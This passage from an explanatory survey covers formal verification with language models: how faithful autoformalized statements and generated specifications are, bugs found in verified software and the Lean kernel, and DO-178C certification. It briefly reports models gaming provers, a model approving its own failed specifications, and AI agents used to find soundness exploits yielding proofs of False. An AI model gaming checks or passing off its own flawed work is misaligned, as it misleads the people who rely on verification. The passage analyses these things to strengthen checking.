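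This method needs no reference translations, but it can miss unfaithful translations. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

All four specialised systems often made false steps provable. Goedel, the best at keeping true steps true, made false steps provable most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often.

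Compiler feedback can also lead a system to correct a mistake that it should have preserved. In *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that kept the Lean statement from compiling. When the system used the compiler's error messages to repair the statement, it also corrected the student's mistake.

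### Statements that compile but mean something else

A Lean statement compiles if it is well formed, even if it doesn't say what was meant. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They measured how often the translations compiled and how often those that compiled were also faithful to the original. They accepted a translation if it compiled and separate runs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

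The agent's translations compiled 87.2% of the time but passed both judges only 57.7% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus quote slightly higher figures for this study, 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority found 54 of them wrong. Real errors therefore account for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

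One of the textbook statements is that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A mathematician takes this to mean that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematics library, however, assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

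Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed the judges. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76.

### Running specifications on examples

A specification for a program can be tested on inputs and outputs whose correct verdicts are known. *Verus-SpecGym* tested specifications this way for 581 contest problems. Language models wrote the specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. *Verus-SpecGym* then converted them into executable code and ran them on an average of more than 200 examples per problem.

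They illustrate the method with a program that must return the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. Each of these faulty specifications fails on a different kind of example:

| Mistake in the specification | Example | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the last | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Rejects a valid input |
| Does not require the list to be sorted | List 3, 2, 3 | Accepts an invalid input |
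| Does not allow −1 as an answer | k = 24 in the first list, answer −1 | Rejects a right answer |
| Allows any position of k | k = 20 in the first list, answer 3 | Accepts a wrong answer |

Many of the invalid inputs and wrong answers came from the contest website, where participants submit inputs designed to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid inputs and right answers for 77% of the problems, but only 58% also rejected all the invalid inputs and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 77.8%.

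Difficulty with the problems themselves does not explain most of the failures. The researchers looked at 187 problems for which Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output. Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

### Comparing specifications with a reference

Examples cover only some inputs, whereas a proof that two specifications are equivalent covers all of them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, used both methods on specifications by GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and other models that are now old. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications:

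- P₀ ⟹ P: the specification allows every input that the reference allows.
- P ⟹ P₀: it allows no other inputs.
- Q ⟹ Q₀: it guarantees everything that the reference guarantees.
- Q₀ ⟹ Q: it requires nothing more of the output.

In one task, the program must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the right length but did not require it to be in the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it therefore allowed the answer [9]. Verus accepted the program and its proof, but the generated postcondition Q does not imply the intended postcondition Q₀.

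Verus accepted 7,081 generated files that the researchers could evaluate, each with a program, a specification and a proof. Only 42.3% of these passed all three further checks: a test for vacuity, a set of examples, and the comparison with the reference. About a quarter failed an example or had a provably vacuous specification. For another 29%, the only evidence of a problem was that Verus had failed to prove one of the implications, which may still be true.

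Vacuous specifications were rare, at about 1.5% of the accepted files, so testing only for vacuity would find few of the problems. However, one system, AutoVerus, produced many more. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus produced output that Verus accepted on 77.0% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a rival system, StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions held for every possible output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also cite research showing that models sometimes game the prover, which inflates their measured accuracy.

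To measure what examples can detect, the researchers took specifications equivalent to their references and changed one condition in each.

| Change | Altered specifications | Detected by examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

Weaker postconditions are the most dangerous of these changes because they can let a wrong program pass, and the examples missed about a fifth of them. The examples detected no stricter postconditions because their right answers came from a reference program whose outputs also met the stricter requirement. Suppose a specification for sorting by last digit also requires numbers with the same last digit to stay in their original order. If the reference program always keeps that order, the examples will not reveal the extra requirement, but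 the specification could still reject a correct program that does not keep it.

Reference specifications can be wrong too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references out of 762, and reviewers found apparent defects in 36. One reference, for finding the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array, although all 11 accepted specifications for that task did. After the researchers added the requirement, Verus could prove 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected reference.

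### Specifications written beside the code

A model that writes a specification for an existing program can copy the program's mistakes into the specification, as it can with tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a plain-language requirement and a C program without telling them whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should fail verification against a faithful specification.

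Suppose the requirement is to return the larger of a and b, but the program always returns a. Three possible postconditions lead to different results:

- "The result is a or b" is too weak, and the faulty program passes.
- "The result is a" describes what the code does, and the faulty program passes.
- "The result is a or b, and neither is larger than the result" is right, and the faulty program fails when b is larger.

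Wang, Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in the models' specifications, and more elaborate prompting did not fully prevent these errors. Verification against the specifications was also worse at distinguishing right programs from wrong ones than HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary language. That comparison treated every program that failed verification as wrong, so a correct program with an incomplete proof also counted against the specifications.

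Models seem to do better when someone has stated the intended behaviour of each function. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with such descriptions, some in English and some as formal conditions. The models had to add whatever VeriFast, a verifier for programs that use pointers, needed to check the functions. They preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions, although only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. They preserved the behaviour of the source code in 91% of cases. In the rest, a successful proof would apply to a different program from the one the user supplied.

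Preserving a specification does not make it complete. In an example that Fan and colleagues use to explain VeriFast, a function adds a value to the end of a linked list. The postcondition requires only that the result is a properly formed list without cycles, so a function that returned the original list unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof is useful for ruling out memory errors, but it does not show that the function adds the value.

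### Models of real systems

Engineers often verify a simplified model of a large system because the full code is too complicated. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write such models of eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another. The systems ranged from a simple operating-system lock to programs that keep several servers in agreement.

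To test whether a TLA+ model conforms to the code, the researchers run the real system and record each action with the states before and after it. A tool then checks whether the model allows each of these steps. In the original experiments, language models did well on the simple lock but poorly on Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol to keep its servers in agreement.

*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, a later SIGOPS article by the developers, reports that newer language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance. When the developers asked Claude to model Etcd, it produced something very close to the model in the original Raft paper, with few of Etcd's own details. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran without errors.

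A model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had two mistakes in the procedure for electing a leader:

- When a server changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote with the new one. The model kept both, so it could reach states that the real system never reaches.
- When a message arrives from a later election round, the real code first advances its own round counter and then processes the message. The model blocked the message, so it never reached states that the real system enters in every election.

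Extra states in a model can cause false alarms, but missing states are worse for safety because a proof about the model does not cover what the real system does in those states.

The developers have since built a specialised agent, Specula, that achieves full conformance scores on all the benchmark's current tasks. Those scores cover only the behaviour the researchers recorded. In one run, for instance, the recordings included no lock requests of a particular kind, so the test could not evaluate that part of the model.

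Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules where possible. Correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting a language model's translation fixes only that one. Engineers can also run the translated model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. An inaccurate translation can still help find bugs, since engineers can confirm each suspected bug in the real code.

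### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the specification on examples | Mistakes that change the verdict on an example | Mistakes on other inputs, and extra requirements that the example outputs happen to meet |
| Proving equivalence with a reference | Differences on any input | Mistakes in the reference |
| Planting faults in the program | Vacuous specifications and postconditions too weak to reject the faults | Missing requirements that no planted fault violates |
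| Human review | Misread or forgotten requirements | Unexpected effects of formal definitions |
| A second model as judge | Many mistakes, at low cost | Mistakes that both models make |

An engineer can test a specification by making small changes to the program, known as planting faults or mutation, and running the verifier again. If a changed program behaves wrongly but still passes, the specification is too weak. In the shortest-list example, a program that returned [9] would pass and reveal the missing requirement, while one that returned a list of the wrong length would fail and reveal nothing. A failure can also be misleading, because the change may break the proof without violating the specification.

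Human reviewers can disagree about whether a translation is faithful. When Zhang and colleagues had three people review 59 translations by another system, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. Lean also confirmed errors in two translations that most reviewers had considered faithful. One had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the theorem is false.

Model judges can also miss errors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of 191 that had failed on an example. Zhang and colleagues' pair of judges did better, agreeing with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of the 59 translations. But the second judge, Gemini, added little, because it accepted almost 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

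A judge's rejections are also more often mistaken as translators improve, just as most of a monitor's alarms can be false when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are wrong, this falls to 8%.

Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of them as translation errors. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean also proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

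Combining remedies helps less if they rely on the same source. *VerusEval* used the reference programs and specifications to label its examples, so a mistake in a reference could affect both the examples and the equivalence proofs.

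## Verified software in use and the bugs that remained

Several programs with machine-checked proofs have been public long enough for outsiders to test, inspect and attack their code. The bugs outsiders reported came from different parts of the trusted base.

### Random tests of C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose result C leaves undefined, so each program should print the same number with any compiler. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority's was probably wrong.

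"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, still had errors, all outside what the proof covered. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves stack memory stores its offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't go below −32,768. CompCert produced an offset of −44,432, and its proof still held because the model did not include the limit. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into binary code, rejected the instruction, so this mistake could not go unnoticed.

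Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the optimisation steps, which rearrange a program to make it faster. The researchers found no such bugs in CompCert. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing it, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could no longer find bugs that produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly compiles the kinds of program Csmith generates, but those programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, which control software often uses.

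The researchers never saw a majority of compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas the separately written missile programs often failed on the same inputs. One possible reason is that the compilers optimise programs differently and so produce different errors.

### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages to keep shared data consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

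Eleven bugs were in the interface, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its clients. A proof relies on assumptions about this code, for example that no message arrives twice. Real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, which could make the data inconsistent in one of the systems.

Three more bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. In one case, the tool reported a successful proof when the solver it depended on had crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules for how the computers respond to each other's messages.

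Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the assumptions behind the proofs, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Since they designed the tests after finding the bugs, this figure doesn't measure how many new bugs the tests would catch. It does suggest that testing is most useful where the proved code interacts with the rest of the system, which in a controller would include the code that reads the sensors.

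### The dispute over Cryspen's library

Cryspen develops libcrux, a library of cryptographic programs in Rust, and has proofs for some of its modules. On 5 February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related Cryspen libraries. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* then listed three errors, two in a specification and one in a proof.

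The errors concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standard FIPS 203 defines it. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328, which it compresses to d bits to save space. To expand a compressed number y, it computes 3329y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder:

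⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification of decompression added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing by 2ᵈ. Adding 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down, is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives ⌊3337/16⌋ = 208, but the specification gave ⌊4993/16⌋ = 312.

The two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, as Symbolic Software writes. It slightly overstates the disagreement by making the same claim for d = 11, where the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs and both give 0 for y = 0.

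The specification also left out a step in encryption. ML-KEM transforms polynomials to multiply them quickly, and it must reverse the transformation before adding the product to ordinary polynomials. Without the reversal, the specification added polynomials that were in different forms.

On both points, the library's running code followed the standard and only the specification was wrong. An attempt to complete the proofs would therefore have failed and revealed the mistakes, contrary to Symbolic Software's argument that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. Nobody noticed the mistakes because the build system assumed the relevant proofs instead of checking them.

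The third error was a false statement in a proof that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. Its results range from 0 to 4095. A developer had apparently copied the line from the function for 1-bit numbers. By default, the proof checker accepted all proofs in modules marked as slow, including this one, without fully checking them. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on the full check. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

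Bhargavan describes what the proofs cover more cautiously than that status page does, noting that not all of libcrux is verified and that users must also trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. Bhargavan also reports that HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

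The post predates the three findings, so it does not address them, but one of its statements is hard to reconcile with them. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen requires all the code to be reverified before it merges any proposed change, which could not have happened if the automated runs skipped the slow modules.

The earlier vulnerabilities endangered users more directly than the specification errors did. In one, a 32-bit message counter in the library hpke-rs returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. With one common encryption method, the repeated counter values would let an attacker forge messages. A complete proof of ML-KEM would not have prevented this, because that proof covers a different program.

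### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Google's OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs in open-source libraries by running them on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that replaced fuzz tests of this kind with proofs.

Claude wrote a proof for each of 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, in a project that took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Rocq's core checked the proofs.

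*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. According to the article, a program of 18,000 machine instructions has about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. People can trust the result without reading the proofs, but someone needs to read the specifications and the models of the processor and of Linux.

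Claude proved properties of compiled RISC-V code rather than source code. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, because a compiler error that could cause a crash would make the proof fail. But phones and laptops with other processors run different machine code, which may contain compiler errors absent from the RISC-V version. For those devices, the proofs are good evidence about the source code but not a guarantee.

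While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory reserved for them. Where Claude fixed a library before proving it, the proof applies only to the fixed version. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets it could not prove, which are not among the 239 successes. Anthropic is also publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and has invited others to check the work.

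The model assumes that the program runs as a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its library code in one file. It therefore excludes errors that arise when several threads change the same data, a program loads other libraries as it runs, or hardware malfunctions. These proofs would not cover a controller that handles sensor readings and operator commands in separate threads.

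Not crashing is also only one of the properties that matter. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would pass.

The project proved that two other programs produce correct results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved it correct against a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation, gave the same results on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 0.05%, or roughly 850 programs, involved known edge cases. This test matters because the proof could succeed even if the formal description contained a mistake.

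### A proof for Signal and its trusted lines

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a device's current keys cannot read its earlier messages. Unlike some of the OSS-Fuzz libraries, libsignal needed no changes.

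In this system, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications. Other agents write the proofs on their own, and Lean must accept each proof against the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. Only the trusted lines need review. They are about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but that is still a lot to review, since even LEDA's 26-line matching checker lacked a necessary test.

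Translating a program into a proof assistant can add components that must be trusted. The Ethereum Foundation says Lean proofs about SP1, a system that proves programs ran correctly, still depend on several things being correct, including the tools that translate SP1 and the RISC-V definition into Lean, any later processing of the translated parts, and the theorem statements with their assumptions.

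### When the bug is in the proof assistant

Compiled Lean programs depend on Lean's runtime, which is C++ code that manages their memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a version of zlib written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find a buffer overflow in the runtime and one way to make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out.

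The overflow was outside Lean's core, so it does not cast doubt on the proof, but a device running the proved program could still fail.

Errors can also occur between the core and the user. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success for a theorem that the core had never properly checked (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026). Lean's `native_decide` feature speeds up a proof by running compiled code and trusting the result. This adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and bugs there have led to proofs of False.

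Several soundness bugs were found in Lean's core in 2026. A soundness bug lets the core accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so a core with such a bug can be made to accept any theorem.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean in July with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program had to run in the same process as Lean's core to exploit it. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Users who don't trust a proof's author can check the proof with comparator, a separate tool that this bug did not affect.

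Ramana Kumar discovered a bug that was more serious because it worked even through comparator. Lean's core skipped a check on certain nested data types, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which fixed the bug six days after the previous one. Nanoda, a separate core that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust, did make this check, so it would seem to be the right defence against such a bug.

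However, the false proof also passed a version of nanoda that was only a week old. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that nanoda had an unrelated bug elsewhere. Lean's core never inspected one expression in the proof, and the old nanoda inspected it but wrongly accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the language model involved had seen the nanoda report.

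Two cores with different bugs protect well against accidents, since an ordinary mistake would have to trigger both bugs, but less well against someone who can deliberately build a false proof that does so. In that case, whether each core has an exploitable bug matters more than the chance that a random proof passes both. A language model rewarded in training for every accepted proof poses the same problem, because it may find such a proof by trial and error.

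Another error came from a shortcut for saving time. Lean's core often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and it stored earlier results for reuse. If it had found that a = b and b = c, it also treated a and c as equal. But its equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions. The result for a and c could therefore be "no" if the core checked them first, but "yes" if it had already checked the other two pairs. The Lean Language Reference describes how a specially made input used this difference to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug, which OpenAI's internal models had helped to find, and the developers removed the shortcut.

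*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness bugs that OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the core. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove False in two different ways. The developers' ability to fix these bugs quickly is encouraging, but the number found within a few months suggests that more may remain.

A second core helps less if it is based on the first. Lean4Lean, a core written in Lean itself, closely follows the official C++ version. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that it probably shares some bugs with the official core and is not really independent. But Lean4Lean has the advantage that researchers are proving it correct, and Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that this work has already exposed one soundness bug. Lean's developers also believe that Lean4Lean does not have a bug that made both nanoda and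 the official core accept the same false proof.

Users can now choose from many Lean kernels. Lean Kernel Arena runs a shared set of tests on more than a dozen of them, including ones written in Haskell, C# and even TeX, a typesetting language.

People already check important results with more than one proof kernel. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, two separate reports described checking the Lean version with the official kernel and with independent ones. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), which examines that proof, separates three questions: whether the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the checking program works correctly, and whether the formal statement matches its intended meaning. Running more kernels helps only with the second question.

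### Where the errors lay

In the table, "outside the proofs" means code that the proofs did not cover, including code assumed to be correct. None of the reports describes a running program that violated a property covered by a complete and correctly checked proof. The entries also depend on where people looked, so an empty cell does not mean there are no errors there.

| Software | In the specification or model | In the proofs or the tools that check them | Outside the proofs |
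|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2011) | Missing limit on a stack offset | None reported | Errors in the front end |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs | 2 bugs | 11 bugs |
| HACL* | 2 mistakes | None reported | Several bugs, mostly in connecting code |
| libcrux | 2 departures from FIPS 203 | A false statement and proofs that nobody checked | Errors in a fallback for some processors and in a wrapper |
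| zlib in Lean | No requirement that ruled out a denial of service | None reported | Buffer overflow in Lean's runtime |
| Lean | None reported | Soundness bugs in the core, and a false report of success | Compiler bugs that affect proofs using `native_decide` |

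## Checkers in aviation and spaceflight

Airborne software has to satisfy a regulator, so the value of a checker's acceptance depends on the certification rules. For most civil aircraft, the rules refer to DO-178C, a standard that industry groups in the US (RTCA) and Europe (EUROCAE) published in 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts it as one way to show that software complies with the law. The agency's American counterpart, the FAA, has a matching document.

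DO-178C assigns software to a level according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level D is for minor effects, and level E is for no effect. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The objectives cover requirements, code, tests and record-keeping.

### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence a regulator requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output without verifying it separately. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Compilers usually don't need qualification because engineers test the compiled program anyway.

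If a tool does need qualification, one of three criteria applies:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but engineers use its result only for the step it automates.

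The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A companion standard, DO-330, lists what each one demands. EASA's document gives these combinations:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
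| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a language model wrote a level A function that limits the rudder angle at high airspeed, and the code went into the aircraft without further verification, the model would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1. Its developers would have to trace the model's design and code to written requirements and test it about as thoroughly as level A software, and nobody knows how to do that for billions of learned parameters.

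If a program verifier proves that the function meets its detailed requirements, and engineers use the proof only for that objective, the verifier falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Its users write down what the tool must do in their project and show by testing that it does. If engineers also use the proof to justify leaving out run-time range checks, criterion 2 applies and the verifier needs TQL-4. In either case, the language model needs no qualification if engineers also verify its output against all the other objectives.

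A checker can be very valuable in certification because it can be qualified in place of a tool that could not be. But TQL-5 is a modest standard that does not require a proof that the verifier is sound, and its tests cover only the intended use.

### What the verifier leaves open

The proof assumes that the rudder function's detailed requirements are correct. If the table of permitted angles contains a wrong value for 250 knots, the proof will confirm that the function complies with that value. DO-178C therefore has separate objectives for the requirements at each stage, and people meet most of them by review.

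Engineers have to verify timing separately. A flight-control program may have to finish its calculations every 10 milliseconds, and a function that returns the correct angle after 12 milliseconds has failed. Engineers need an upper limit on the execution time for the actual processor, including memory delays. They also have to show that the program doesn't run out of memory and works on the real hardware.

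Then there is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The tests must come from the requirements, not from the code. Level C requires them to execute every statement, and level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds that each condition within a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. For the decision "airborne and (fast or high)", four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

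| Test | Airborne | Fast | High | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "airborne", 1 and 3 only in "fast", and 3 and 4 only in "high". The outcome changes in each pair.

Coverage can reveal generated code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the model added a branch that sets a maintenance flag whenever the measured airspeed is exactly zero. If the specification mentions only the rudder angle, the proof would still succeed. But if no requirement leads to a test with zero airspeed, the coverage report will show that the branch never ran, and an engineer has to explain it or remove it.

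### Language models and the MISRA C++ rules

DO-178C also requires source code to follow a written coding standard. A common choice for C++ is MISRA C++, which forbids or restricts error-prone constructs. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for code that is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++ and implements popular algorithms for checksums, which are numbers a receiver recomputes to detect damaged data. Umer then checked the code with PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser.

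| Model | Lines | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No, 2 errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, 2 warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, 3 warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not compile. The totals depend heavily on how the analyser counts violations. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of test data, and only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the checksum functions.

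That one was in a function that calculates Fletcher-16, a checksum made of two running sums. The function shifts the second sum left by eight bits, and the rule requires the code to convert the result explicitly back to 16 bits. ChatGPT added the conversion when Umer asked for it. The correction does not change any output, because the sum is at most 254 and the shifted value is therefore at most 254 × 256 = 65,024, which fits in 16 bits.

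Code can also be wrong in ways that the coding rules don't cover. Fletcher-16 takes remainders after division by 255. If the program divided by 256 instead, it would compute the wrong checksum without breaking any further rule. Umer concludes that generated code needs a thorough review or a compliance check before use in a safety-critical system, but a compliance check alone would not find this error. The experiment was also small, with one prompt and one program per model, and all five models are now old.

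### Formal methods and Airbus's trials of CompCert

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify that the method is sound and that every assumption holds. These requirements cover part of what TQL-5 leaves out.

If proofs replace the tests of the detailed requirements, there are no test runs from which to measure coverage. DO-333 asks for other evidence:

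- The proofs cover each requirement completely.
- The requirements define the output for every input condition.
- The code contains no unintended dependence between inputs and outputs.
- The code contains no part that can never run or that no requirement explains.

The last two should expose the maintenance flag in the rudder function. Some testing on the target computer is still required, because a proof describes only a model of the machine.

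Airbus began using formal methods before DO-333 existed. For some of the A380's software, it replaced unit tests with proofs in the Caveat verifier. It later tested the verified compiler CompCert on level A flight-control software.

At level A, the certification rules require extra verification if the compiled code contains anything engineers cannot trace directly to the source. Optimisation makes tracing difficult because it rearranges and merges instructions. Airbus had therefore compiled its flight-control code with most optimisations turned off. Each type of block in the control diagrams then produced a recognisable pattern of instructions, but the code was slow because it repeatedly moved values to and from memory.

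CompCert instead relies on a proof that the optimised code behaves as the source does, so the two need not look alike. In the trials, CompCert's code had a calculated worst-case execution time about 12% lower on average than the unoptimised code, a useful gain for a computer with a fixed time for each cycle. The proof does not cover execution time, so the engineers obtained the figure from a separate timing analyser. To help with this analysis, CompCert carried notes from the source code, such as limits on loops, through to the compiled program.

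### Ariane 5 and the conversions left unprotected

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

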